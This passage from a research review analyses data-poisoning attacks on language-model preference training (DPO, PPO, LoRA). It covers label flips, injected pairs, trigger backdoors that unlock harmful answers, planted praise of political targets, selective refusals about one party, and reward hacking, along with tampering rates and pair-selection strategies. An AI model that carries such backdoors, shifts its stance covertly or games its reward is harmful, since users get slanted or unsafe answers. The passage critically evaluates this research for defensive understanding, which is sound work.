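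number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − ε) / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. Applied to the refugee example with ε at zero, this gives 62 if the two answers' features are exact opposites. If their features differ by a length of only 1, it gives 31, although the attack still takes 62 flips. The bound can therefore be well below the true number.

Yang, Xu and Lai say that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given g. In ordinary DPO, g is also proportional to β, so the two effects cancel, and the number of flips needed depends on how far the labels have to move. Their claim is therefore consistent with the refugee example, where a smaller β made the attack easier. The loss Yang, Xu and Lai use includes an extra penalty on changes to the weights, which doesn't shrink with β. Where that penalty is strong, a smaller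 β could make the attack harder.

They also give conditions under which no choice of K flips can succeed. One of them is

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² · [K + μK(K − 1)]

B is the most that any single flip can shift the gradient, and μ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two of these shifts, on a scale from 0 to 1. 100 flips can move the gradient by at most 10 times B if their shifts are all at right angles, but by up to 100 times B if they all point the same way. Pairs about one political issue probably resemble one another, so this condition may offer little protection there. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds a defence on the same fixed shift.

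The experiments were small. Yang, Xu and Lai took 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, flipped seven labels at random, and used the resulting model as the attacker's target. Their methods identified all seven flips. The model retrained with those flips was about 19 times as far from the clean-trained model as from the target. This confirms that the flips had an effect, but the target was known to be reachable because it was made by flipping labels. In a related test, the trained model stayed close to the target even when one of the methods picked many wrong labels, so closeness to the target is weak evidence that a method has found the right labels.

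For a neural network, the effect of a flip on the gradient can still be calculated exactly, but it changes as the network learns. Flips chosen to cancel the gradient at one set of weights may not lead training to those weights, and the lower bound no longer holds. If a separate reward model computes a simple weighted sum, the effect of each flip is again fixed, but the language model's final behaviour also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

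### Adding pairs to an existing dataset

Nika and colleagues analyse adding pairs under similar assumptions. Their attacker knows the whole training setup and can write answers whose features differ in any way the attack requires, so it has far more freedom than an attacker who can only flip labels. They derive upper and lower bounds on the number of new pairs needed. These bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset and on how far the attacker's target is from the reference model. They also use the bounds to compare DPO with training through a reward model.

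Yang, Xu and Lai summarise the result as showing that the number of additions needed grows in proportion to the original dataset. The same is true in the refugee example if the number of refugee pairs grows in proportion to the rest. With 4,000 refugee pairs split 60:40, the number of additions needed rises from 139 to 1,390. If the dataset grows only through pairs on other subjects, 139 additions are still enough in the example. Whether they would be enough for a real model would depend on how much those other pairs influence its answers about refugees.

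## How small a share of tampered pairs has been enough in experiments?

In one attack, tampered pairs making up 1 percent of a preference dataset were enough to make a language model praise or criticise political targets without any trigger. Some attacks have worked with smaller shares, but they had narrower aims, such as promoting a single answer or getting the model to refuse questions about one party's health policy. None of these experiments measured stance, so they are better evidence of what a model mentions, and in what tone, than of which side it takes.

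### Praise and criticism without a trigger

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen target in a chosen tone. Their six targets were refugees, Antifa, Planned Parenthood, Pfizer, Shell and Coca-Cola. For each target, they ran one attack to plant praise and another to plant criticism on each of two public datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

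The researchers added new pairs without changing the existing ones. They had Google's PaLM 2 rewrite ordinary answers to mention the target in the wanted tone. At least half of the new pairs matched such an answer, marked as preferred, with an ordinary rejected one. In the rest, the rejected answer had the opposite tone. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which comes from Reddit, the 3,500 added pairs equaled 1 percent of the original 348,718. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the 2,000 added pairs equaled 4.6 percent of the original 43,835.

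They then put an 11-billion-parameter model through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, trained a reward model on the pairs, and finished with best-of-N selection, a simpler alternative to PPO. In each of three rounds, the language model generated 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest.

They counted an attack as successful if mentions in the wanted tone became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10 percent of answers. By that standard 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. The final share was above 95 percent in nine of them and below 20 percent in three. These are the results for the three political targets, with the share of answers in the wanted tone after supervised fine-tuning and after the third round:

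| Target | Dataset | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | HH-RLHF | 3.1% → 99.7% | 0.3% → 1.9% |
| Refugees | SHP | 8.1% → 33.9% | 3.0% → 16.4% |
| Antifa | HH-RLHF | 9.2% → 100% | 1.9% → 55.7% |
| Antifa | SHP | 24.4% → 99.7% | 13.3% → 38.9% |
| Planned Parenthood | HH-RLHF | 12.1% → 99.5% | 2.4% → 75.2% |
| Planned Parenthood | SHP | 18.9% → 96.3% | 2.7% → 1.2% |

Repeated selection explains how such small starting shares could grow so much. Suppose 3 percent of a model's answers praise refugees, spread evenly over all prompts. A batch of 32 answers then has a 62 percent chance of including at least one that does, and a reward model that reliably prefers such answers will select one as a training example. The actual increase on HH-RLHF was slower at first, with praise for refugees rising from 3.1 percent to 20.2 percent in the first round, then to 78.6 and 99.7 percent in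 the next two.

The strongest attacks were also very conspicuous. The test prompts were ordinary, so a model that praises refugees in 99.7 percent of its answers does so even when the user has asked about something else. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only for certain prompts, but they did not test this. They also did not ask the model whether a country should admit more refugees, so the experiment shows a change in sentiment but not whether the model's stance changed.

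Praise was easier to plant than criticism, with 11 of 12 attacks succeeding for praise and 7 of 12 for criticism. The pattern also held for companies, where five of six attacks succeeded for praise and three of six for criticism. This suggests that the difference came from tone, and not from models moving left more easily than right, although all three political targets have more sympathy on the left. The language model seems to have been less likely to criticise any target than to praise it. After supervised fine-tuning on SHP, it produced the wanted praise in 19 percent of answers on average and the wanted criticism in only 6 percent. On HH-RLHF the averages were 10 percent and 1 percent. A test with targets that conservatives favour, such as a gun-rights group, would separate the effect of tone from the effect of politics.

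The reward model's new preference also extended to related subjects. When the researchers replaced "refugees" with "migrants" in answers praising refugees, the HH-RLHF reward model still ranked those answers above the original preferred ones 91 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. Replacing Planned Parenthood with "family planning clinics" lowered the figure more, from 96 to 71 percent. Tampering that targets one name may therefore affect answers about the wider issue, though the researchers checked this only in the reward model.

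### Two thresholds, and what they leave out

Baumgärtner and colleagues found two conditions that predicted an attack's success. They report that the tampered reward model had to rank the attacker's answer above the original preferred answer to the same prompt at least 82.8 percent of the time. They also found that every attack succeeded when the language model already mentioned the target in the wanted tone more than 5.3 percent of the time before the rounds of selection began.

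A reward-model figure of at least 82.8 percent was nearly necessary for an attack to succeed. Three of the four attacks below that level failed. The fourth, criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, succeeded, appearing in 11.2 percent of answers with a reward-model figure of only 71.4 percent. Three attacks at or above 82.8 percent also failed.

Starting above 5.3 percent was sufficient but not necessary, since all 12 attacks that did so succeeded, as did six of the 12 that started at or below it, including one that promoted praise for refugees on HH-RLHF. The researchers infer that someone who can tamper only with the reward model's data would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions more than 5.3 percent of the time, but those last six successes make that requirement look too strict. Both numbers come from these 24 attacks, and nobody has tested them on another model.

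In all 24 attacks, the researchers tampered with the supervised fine-tuning data as well as the preference pairs. They added 2,000 of the rewritten answers to the SHP fine-tuning data and 1,000 to the HH-RLHF data, equal to 5.1 and 2.3 percent of the original prompts. An attacker who could tamper only with preference pairs would probably do worse. Fu and colleagues ran their own attack on each stage separately, and supervised fine-tuning was the more vulnerable stage for all three models they compared. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the average effect was 86 percentage points when they tampered with supervised fine-tuning and under 4 when they tampered with preference training.

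Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained reward models with injection rates below 1 percent, and the attack still partly worked. With 1,000 injected pairs in HH-RLHF, half the original number, the reward model ranked the attacker's answers above the original preferred ones 86 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent before. But it ranked an ordinary good answer above one that mentioned the target in the wrong tone only 21 percent of the time, down from 79 percent. The smaller number of pairs was enough to make the reward model favor answers that mentioned the target, but not to make it reliably favor the intended tone, which an attacker needs in order to change a model's stance. The researchers did not train language models at these lower rates.

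### Mentions of Trump and immigration in 22 models

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested one language model. In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues ran the same attack on each of 22 models, which makes it the best evidence on how widely models differ. They altered 3 percent of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF (4,824 pairs) by rewriting the preferred answer to mention a chosen subject and adding a trigger to the prompt. They trained each model with DPO and gave it 8,552 test prompts containing the trigger. They measured success as the share of answers that mentioned the subject minus the same share for a model trained on the untampered data. The trigger makes this an easier task than Baumgärtner's, since attacks on DPO without one have needed far more tampered data.

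For "Trump" the increase ranged from 1 to 96 percentage points, with a median of about 20. Nine of the 22 models moved by less than three points and five by more than 75. For "Immigration" the range was 0.1 to 82 points and the median about 32. Here are the results for four families of models:

| Model | Parameters | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | +2.5 | +17.4 |
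| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | +41.9 | +56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | +14.2 | +32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | +1.7 | +40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | +83.7 | +79.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | +76.8 | +18.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | +95.9 | +72.4 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | +2.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | +86.1 | +64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | +47.0 | +0.8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 billion | +2.2 | +1.7 |
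| Yi 1.5 | 9 billion | +1.8 | +0.1 |

A model's size is a poor predictor of how easily the attack shifts its positions. The largest Qwen 2.5 models were generally easier to shift than the smallest, but the larger Llama 2 model was far harder to shift than the smaller one. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related and the same size, yet the attack raised mentions of immigration by 64 points in one and by less than a point in the other. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data, architecture and training methods may explain the variation.

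A model that scores low in this table may still be vulnerable. In a separate test with "Tesla" as the subject, changing only the trigger raised Llama 3 8B's result from 5 points to 97. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so some of the erratic differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance.

None of these scores measures stance, and a mention can be unrelated to politics. In one of the paper's sample records, Trump's name appears in an answer about comfortable trousers for boys. Fu and colleagues also ran a sentiment classifier on the answers that mentioned a subject. For Llama 3 8B, 60 percent of the answers mentioning immigration were neutral in tone, 27 percent were positive and 13 percent were negative. The classifier judged the tone of the whole answer, which may be unrelated to immigration policy.

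### How quickly mentions rise with the tampering rate

Fu and colleagues varied the tampering rate from 0.01 to 5 percent for three models and fitted a curve to each set of results. For Qwen 1.5 14B and "Trump" they obtained

log f = 182.42 r − 5.82

Here f is the share of answers that mention Trump when the prompt contains the trigger, and r is the tampering rate as a fraction, so 3 percent is 0.03. The logarithm must be natural, although the paper doesn't give its base. At r = 0, a natural logarithm gives f = 0.3 percent, or about 25 of the 8,552 answers, which is close to the 33 in which the clean-trained model mentioned Trump. A base-10 logarithm would give about 0.01 mentions.

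The curve then implies the following:

| Tampering rate | Tampered pairs | Answers mentioning Trump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 3,216 | 11% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 71% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 2,700% |

At a tampering rate of 3 percent, the measured figure was 83 percent, so the curve is roughly right there. The last row is impossible because the formula passes 100 percent at a tampering rate of about 3.2 percent. The formula therefore can't hold over the whole range that Fu and colleagues tested, and the true curve must flatten near the top.

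The formula also doesn't match the graph. According to a footnote, both axes of the graph are logarithmic, so a straight line would mean that mentions grow as a power of the tampering rate. But the formula takes the logarithm of mentions alone, which makes them grow exponentially with the tampering rate.

Fu and colleagues report how well each line fits using R², the share of the variation in log f that the line accounts for. They describe most of the values as close to 1, and four of the six are at least 0.97. The two lowest are both for Trump, at 0.89 for Phi-2 and 0.71 for Llama 3 8B. At a tampering rate of 3 percent, the Llama formula for Trump predicts mentions in 189 percent of answers, but the measured figure was 86 percent.

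The researchers' formula points against the conclusion they draw from these fits, that even a minimal amount of tampered data can substantially change a model's behaviour. It gives 25 mentions of Trump for clean data and about 30 when 0.1 percent of the data is tampered with. Each further percentage point multiplies mentions by about six, so nearly all of the increase comes between 2 and 3 percent. In the refugee example, the effect also rose slowly at first and then suddenly.

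### A few flips aimed at one answer

The smallest effective share of flipped labels, 0.3 percent, comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They used PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs labeled for harmlessness, and a reward model based on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. They took the answer that a reward model trained on clean data scored lowest and tried to make the tampered model rank it above the others. Flipping roughly 90 labels achieved this with a 100 percent success rate. They ran the experiment only once because it required so much computing.

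They then used tampered reward models to train a language model, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. The language model chose that answer less than 1 percent of the time without tampering, 93 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels flipped, and 99 percent of the time with 5 percent flipped.

Wu and colleagues attribute the small number of flips needed to the dataset, which repeats a limited set of prompts and answers. Many pairs therefore contain answers identical or very similar to the target, and the attack flips those pairs. The share of on-topic pairs flipped must have been far higher than 0.3 percent, although they don't report it. The same kind of attack was much weaker on other data. In three simulated robot-control tasks, flipping 10 percent of the labels succeeded about 90 percent of the time in one task and a little over half the time in the other two.

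A political dataset that repeated one question about refugees with the same few answers would closely resemble the two-answer example and be similarly vulnerable to tampering. Most preference datasets have varied prompts. Using them to change a model's stance means changing its answers to questions that appear nowhere in the data, which is a different goal from promoting one known answer.

### Refusal as a form of bias

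A model can also favour one side by refusing to discuss the other. If it explains the Republican Party's record on health care but refuses to explain the Democrats', or the reverse, its users hear only one side, even though no sentence in its answers is slanted.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse in this way, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA rather than preference training. Their targets were the Democratic Party, men, gamers and lawyers. They mixed refusals to questions about a target with ordinary instruction data. They also added the same questions about comparable groups, with normal answers, so that the model would learn to refuse only questions about the target.

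When tampered examples made up 2 percent of the training data, Llama 2 7B refused 68 percent of questions about the targets on average. At 12 percent, four models refused around 90 percent of such questions on average, but only about 2 percent of questions on unrelated subjects. A narrower attack, meant to make a model refuse questions about the Democratic Party only when they concerned health policy, required tampering with only 0.2 percent of the data. Llama 2 7B then refused 73 percent of those questions and Llama 3.1 8B refused 76 percent.

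If Al Mamun and colleagues used 10,000 training examples, as in their main experiments, 0.2 percent is 20 examples. But they trained for 100 passes through the data in those experiments, whereas Fu and colleagues made one. Over 100 passes, 20 examples amount to 2,000 exposures, and a single pass might have had much less effect.

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusal is easier to plant than new behaviour because safety training has already taught the model to refuse, so an attack only has to change the range of subjects it refuses. Someone could write the same attack as preference pairs, with a refusal as the preferred answer, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not test a Republican target. A study that measured stance and discarded refusals could miss such an attack completely.

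### Is it the number or the share that matters?

If an attack needs a fixed number of examples, the percentages so far are misleading, because 250 records are 2.5 percent of a dataset of 10,000 but 0.0025 percent of a dataset of ten million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed in pretraining stays roughly the same as the dataset grows.

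In one experiment, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents through the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data.

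The pattern also held in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whether the attack worked still depended mostly on the number of tampered examples.

Nobody appears to have tested on preference data whether the number of tampered pairs matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on tampering after pretraining, including PoisonBench, did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and tampered data. Fu and colleagues did vary the tampering rate, but within a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of tampered pairs rose together and their effects can't be separated.

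There is good reason to expect a different result for a stance, which ordinary clean data can contradict. Clean data contains no examples with an attacker's trigger, so adding more of it adds almost nothing that contradicts a trigger attack. The design of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment illustrates this. They increased the harmless instruction data a hundredfold, but always matched the number of clean refusals of harmful requests, the examples closest to the tampered ones, to the number of tampered examples. In the refugee example, this would mean adding pairs on cooking and programming while keeping the number of clean pairs on refugees in proportion to the attack.

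An attack on a model's general stance on immigration has no trigger to distinguish the tampered pairs from honest ones, so honest pairs about immigration directly counteract it. If a real model behaves like the refugee example, the number of tampered pairs needed should depend on the number of honest immigration pairs, not on the size of the rest of the dataset. A researcher could test this by keeping the number of tampered immigration pairs fixed, at 200 for example, and separately increasing the number of unrelated pairs and the number of honest immigration pairs.

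Results in Baumgärtner and colleagues' appendix allow the closest thing to such a test. They added the same 2,000-pair mixture to HH-RLHF and to SHP, which is about eight times larger, and trained reward models on each. The rate at which the reward model ranked the attacker's answers above the original preferred ones rose from 22 to 88 percent on HH-RLHF, but only from 65 to 79 percent on SHP. The same number of pairs thus had a smaller effect in the larger dataset, even allowing for SHP's higher starting point. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a fixed number of pairs is enough, because the datasets also differ in their sources, the length of their answers and the quality of the original replies.

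### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have flipped labels on a named policy issue at several tampering rates and measured the model's stance at each one. Bhatia and colleagues studied abortion and immigration, but they tested only the two extremes, with all labels favouring one side or all favouring the other. Entezami and Naseh flipped labels in steps from 25 to 100 percent of the on-topic pairs, but their topic was hate speech and they measured a reward score. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) argues that label flips are a practical threat because the attacker doesn't have to inject many new pairs. That argument is weaker for politics, where most existing pairs don't set one side against the other.

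The missing experiment would be cheap by the standards of this field. It needs a few thousand pairs with opposing answers on abortion or immigration, a realistic split of honest labels, and several training runs at each of perhaps six on-topic shares, in both political directions. Until someone runs it, any figure for how many flips would change a chatbot's stance on immigration is an extrapolation from attacks like these:

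| Study | Target | Trigger | Tampering rate | Count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | Praise or criticism of six targets | No | 1.0% | 3,500 pairs, plus 2,000 fine-tuning answers | 8 of 12 attacks succeeded |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Praise or criticism of six targets | No | 4.6% | 2,000 pairs, plus 1,000 fine-tuning answers | 10 of 12 attacks succeeded |
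| Fu and colleagues | Mentions of Trump | Yes | 3% | 4,824 pairs | +1 to +96 points across 22 models |
| Fu and colleagues | Mentions of immigration | Yes | 3% | 4,824 pairs | +0.1 to +82 points across 22 models |
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | One chosen answer | No | 0.3% | About 90 flips | 100% success in one run |
| Wu and colleagues, language model | One chosen answer | No | 1% | About 300 flips | Model chose it 93% of the time |
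| Hilel and colleagues, DPO | A false claim about an invented animal | No | 10% | 200 pairs | False choice in 11% of multiple-choice questions |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Refusal on the Democratic Party and health policy | No | 0.2% | About 20 fine-tuning examples | 73% to 76% refused |
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | Gibberish | Yes | 0.00016% of training text | 250 pretraining documents | Attack succeeded |

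## Are PPO, DPO and LoRA equally easy to tamper with?

In most experiments, tampering has worked better against DPO than against PPO. How the attackers picked the pairs explains most of the gap in the best-known claim, which is that DPO fails when 0.5 percent of the pairs have been tampered with and PPO only at 4 percent. There is less evidence on LoRA, and it comes from other kinds of training.

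PPO and DPO are training objectives, while LoRA is a choice about which weights to train. A developer can combine either objective with LoRA or with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

### Why methods with the same optimum can respond differently

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO guarantees that PPO and DPO produce the same model from the same preference pairs only if the models are flexible enough to fit any pattern in the labels and training reaches the optimum. Tampering should then affect both methods equally, but real training meets neither condition.

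The reward model is one reason the methods differ. PPO uses it to score answers that nobody has labelled, so the effect of flipping a preference label depends on how the reward model generalises from the labelled pairs. Flipping the label on a pair about refugee housing may or may not also change the scores of answers about asylum law.

PPO and DPO also differ in where the answers come from. *BiasGRPO* (2026) describes DPO as offline, because it trains on answers already in the dataset, and PPO as online, because the language model writes the answers that the reward model scores. PPO can therefore reward only answers that the model produces.

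Suppose a tampered reward model gives higher scores to answers that argue for admitting fewer refugees, and PPO samples 2,000 answers to questions about refugees. If one in 1,000 of the language model's answers argues for this, PPO will have about two such answers to reward. If one in ten does, it will have about 200. DPO trains on the answers in the dataset that argue for admitting fewer refugees, however unlikely the model was to write them.

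This obstacle is probably smaller for politics than for the harmful instructions used in most PPO experiments. A safety-trained model almost never explains how to commit a crime, but most models will sometimes argue for either side of an immigration debate. Baumgärtner and colleagues' selection rounds also depend on what the model itself writes, but they still amplified rare praise for refugees until it appeared in nearly every answer.

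The clearest political difference between the two methods comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who found a large shift under DPO and none under PPO when every label favoured support for immigration. A shortage of supportive answers cannot explain this, because their model already leaned towards support and must have produced plenty of them. Possible explanations are that the reward model learned the preference poorly, or that the PPO run was too short or too tightly restrained.

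PPO is also more prone to reward hacking than DPO, according to *BiasGRPO*. In reward hacking, a model learns to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons. If tampering makes a reward model score one political phrase slightly too highly, PPO can train the language model to use that phrase more and more.

### Where the 0.5 percent figure comes from

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model give harmful answers whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They flipped labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 pairs, and added the trigger to the prompts of the flipped pairs. Half a percent of that dataset is about 212 pairs.

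Of the four ways tested to pick which pairs to flip, the most effective was to train a model with DPO on the untouched data and flip the pairs where it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. Picking pairs by the direction in which they pushed training was less effective, but still better than picking at random. Spreading the most strongly favoured pairs across different subjects did not improve the results.

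GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 2 7B after two and five passes through the data, where the selected pairs are those with the largest lead:

| Tampering rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
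| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selected pairs at 0.5 percent had hardly any effect after two passes, but after five passes they did as much damage as random pairs at 4 percent.

The figure also depends on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues' other measure used a reward model trained on clean data to score how much more harmful the answers became when the trigger was present. After five passes, it gave these results, where a higher number means more harm:

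| Model | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

For Mistral and Gemma, tampering with a selected 0.5 percent of pairs had only about half the effect of tampering with a random 4 percent. A selected 1 percent came close to the random result or exceeded it on all three models, so selection cut the number of pairs needed about fourfold. The eightfold reduction implied by the headline figure holds only for Llama 2.

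To select pairs, the attacker needs the full dataset and a copy of the model to train on it, which a paid annotator would not normally have. Pairs selected with one model may not suit another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

### The PPO side of the comparison

The 4 percent figure for PPO comes from an earlier experiment by Rando and Tramèr (2024), described in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They tried to plant a trigger that would unlock any kind of harmful answer, and found this much harder than planting the narrower backdoors of earlier work. Pathmanathan and colleagues put the required tampering rate at 4 percent or more in one passage and at 3 to 4 percent in another.

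Pathmanathan and colleagues report that DPO and PPO were both compromised when around 4 to 5 percent of the preference pairs, chosen at random, were tampered with. They ran PPO only once, with 10 percent of the pairs flipped at random and β at 0.1, and it did about as badly as DPO.

Choosing which pairs to flip helped the attack against DPO but not against PPO. Rando and Tramèr had also tried flipping the pairs with the largest gap between the two answers' rewards when attacking PPO, but this did not make the attack more efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make it robust to this kind of selection, but they did not test this.

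The log-linear model that Yang, Xu and Lai analyse suggests why selection works so well against DPO. If clean training moves the weights from w₀ to w, the preferred answer's lead in a pair is

m = β · (w − w₀) · d

where d is the difference between the two answers' features. Flipping the pair shifts the gradient by β · d. The part of that shift which works directly against what clean training learned is m divided by the length of w − w₀, so ranking pairs by their lead also ranks them by how strongly a flip would undo clean training.

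The same argument applies to a log-linear reward model, so selection should help there too. If it does, the advantage must disappear later, when the language model learns from the scores. A neural network's features also change during training, which may be why the selected pairs differed so much between models.

### Without a trigger

An attacker who wants every user to get a slanted answer about immigration cannot rely on a trigger, and DPO was much harder to corrupt without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping the 25 percent of pairs with the largest lead had about the same effect on Mistral 7B as flipping 50 percent at random. They call a rate of 25 percent impractical. Backdoors worked considerably better than these attacks, even when the pairs were picked at random.

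Those rates are close to the share of on-topic pairs that were tampered with, because nearly every pair in a harmlessness dataset concerns harmlessness. In a general dataset where only 1 percent of the pairs concerned immigration, flipping a quarter of those pairs would alter 0.25 percent of the dataset.

The 50 percent result also means less than it seems to. Flipping half the labels at random leaves as many wrong labels as correct ones, so the data should teach the model almost nothing about harmlessness. An attack that matches this result has cancelled the safety training, which is easier than teaching the model to prefer harm. An equivalent attack on political preference data would leave the model with the stance it had before preference training.

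### The effect of β and training length

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β makes a model easier to corrupt. They tested Llama 2 7B with triggers in 4 and 5 percent of the pairs. This finding agrees with the two-answer formula.

More passes through the data generally helped the attack too. For Llama 2 with 4 percent random pairs, GPT-4's rating rose from 2.45 after two passes to 3.43 after five. At 5 percent, the rating stayed at 2.93, but the reward-model measure rose from 2.12 to 4.26.

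Training length matters especially for backdoors. At any tampering rate, all the labels on triggered prompts agree, so a perfectly trained model would always follow them. A small attack can still fail because training stops before the model has seen the trigger often enough. On an immigration question without a trigger, extra training would mostly reinforce whichever side most of the labels favor.

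Comparing two attacks by their tampering rates alone is therefore risky. Over five passes, 212 pairs amount to 1,060 exposures to the trigger. A study that makes one pass would need a tampering rate of 2.5 percent to match that number.

### A closer comparison from 2026

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tampered with both DPO and PPO in the same study. They used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They then ran DPO or PPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, flipping randomly picked pairs and adding a trigger to them.

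They also tampered with the fine-tuning stage in some runs, by adding the trigger to a share of the refusal examples and replacing the refusals with harmful answers. Success meant that the final model complied with a harmful request containing the trigger:

| Stages tampered with | Share tampered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, followed by clean DPO | Up to 4% of refusals | 0% |
| DPO only | 1.5% of pairs | 92.8% |
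| DPO only | 2% of pairs | 100% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.5% of refusals, 1% of pairs | 100% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 2% of refusals, 0.5% of pairs | 60.8% |
| Reward model only, followed by PPO | 5% of pairs | Near zero |

The DPO rows are for Qwen 1.7B, but the paper doesn't make clear which model the PPO row is for. The chart's caption names Qwen 1.7B, and the chart shows the combined attack on PPO largely succeeding, but the text describes that model as completely resistant to this attack.

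When the attack used randomly chosen pairs and a trigger, DPO failed completely at 2 percent poisoning, while PPO held at 5 percent. This is better evidence of a difference between the two methods than the 0.5 and 4 percent figures, because neither of these attacks selected which pairs to poison.

PPO resisted tampering only when the earlier stage was clean. When Sanderson and colleagues tampered with 2 percent of the refusals and 5 percent of the pairs, the attack succeeded on the three larger models, but Qwen 1.7B still resisted with 10 percent of the pairs flipped. Clean PPO reduced the success of the fine-tuning attack to near zero on every model.

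We would expect this pattern if PPO's main protection is that the model has to write an answer before training can reward it. Tampered fine-tuning teaches the model to write harmful answers when it sees the trigger, and the tampered reward model then rewards them. The researchers' three-stage runs also fit this explanation. After a round of clean DPO between the tampered fine-tuning and the tampered PPO, the model mostly lost the behaviour, and PPO could not restore it. A backdoor planted during the DPO stage did survive into PPO.

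A political attack may not need such preparation, because the model can already argue both sides. PPO could therefore be less resistant to a change of stance than it was to the attacks in these experiments.

Sanderson and colleagues say their DPO results show that an attacker does better to split a fixed budget between stages. They treat 1.5 percent of the pairs as equal to 0.5 percent of the refusals plus 1 percent of the pairs, but the two datasets differ in size. If they trained on all 42,537 pairs, the split attack did better with fewer altered records, about 450 compared with about 640 for the DPO-only attack.

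A larger problem with comparing DPO and PPO is that the two runs differed in more than the objective. DPO used full fine-tuning with β at 0.1, while PPO used LoRA with β at 0.3. In the two-answer formula, if the reference model favors neither answer, a two-to-one majority among the labels becomes odds of about 1,000 to 1 when β is 0.1, but only about 10 to 1 when it is 0.3. Some of PPO's apparent strength could therefore come from the heavier penalty that a higher β imposes. The researchers raised PPO's learning rate to compensate for LoRA, but did not run both methods with the same settings.

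### A theory that favours DPO

Nika and colleagues reach a conclusion that looks like the opposite. They compare how many new pairs an attacker must add to move each kind of model to a chosen target, and find that DPO becomes relatively harder to attack as the target gets further from the reference model. Their result rests on a lower limit for DPO, which in slightly simplified form is

pairs needed ≥ λ · (D − e)² / 0.278 − N

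D is the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's, e is how far from the target the attacker is willing to end up, and N is the number of honest pairs. The number λ sets the strength of an extra penalty on changes to the weights, separate from β. Dividing this limit by the largest number of pairs an attack on reward-based training could need gives a ratio, and if it is above 1, DPO is the harder of the two to attack.

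The limit is of little use for a large dataset. In the refugee example, with 40,000 pairs and a reference model that favours one answer by 9 to 1, making the two answers equally likely takes a distance of only 1.1 if their features are exact opposites. With λ at 1, the formula gives a minimum of minus 39,996 poisoned pairs, which any attack would meet. The target would have to be about 105 away before the limit rose above zero. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that their result needs a distant target or a small honest dataset, and argue that real attackers usually want a target far from the reference model.

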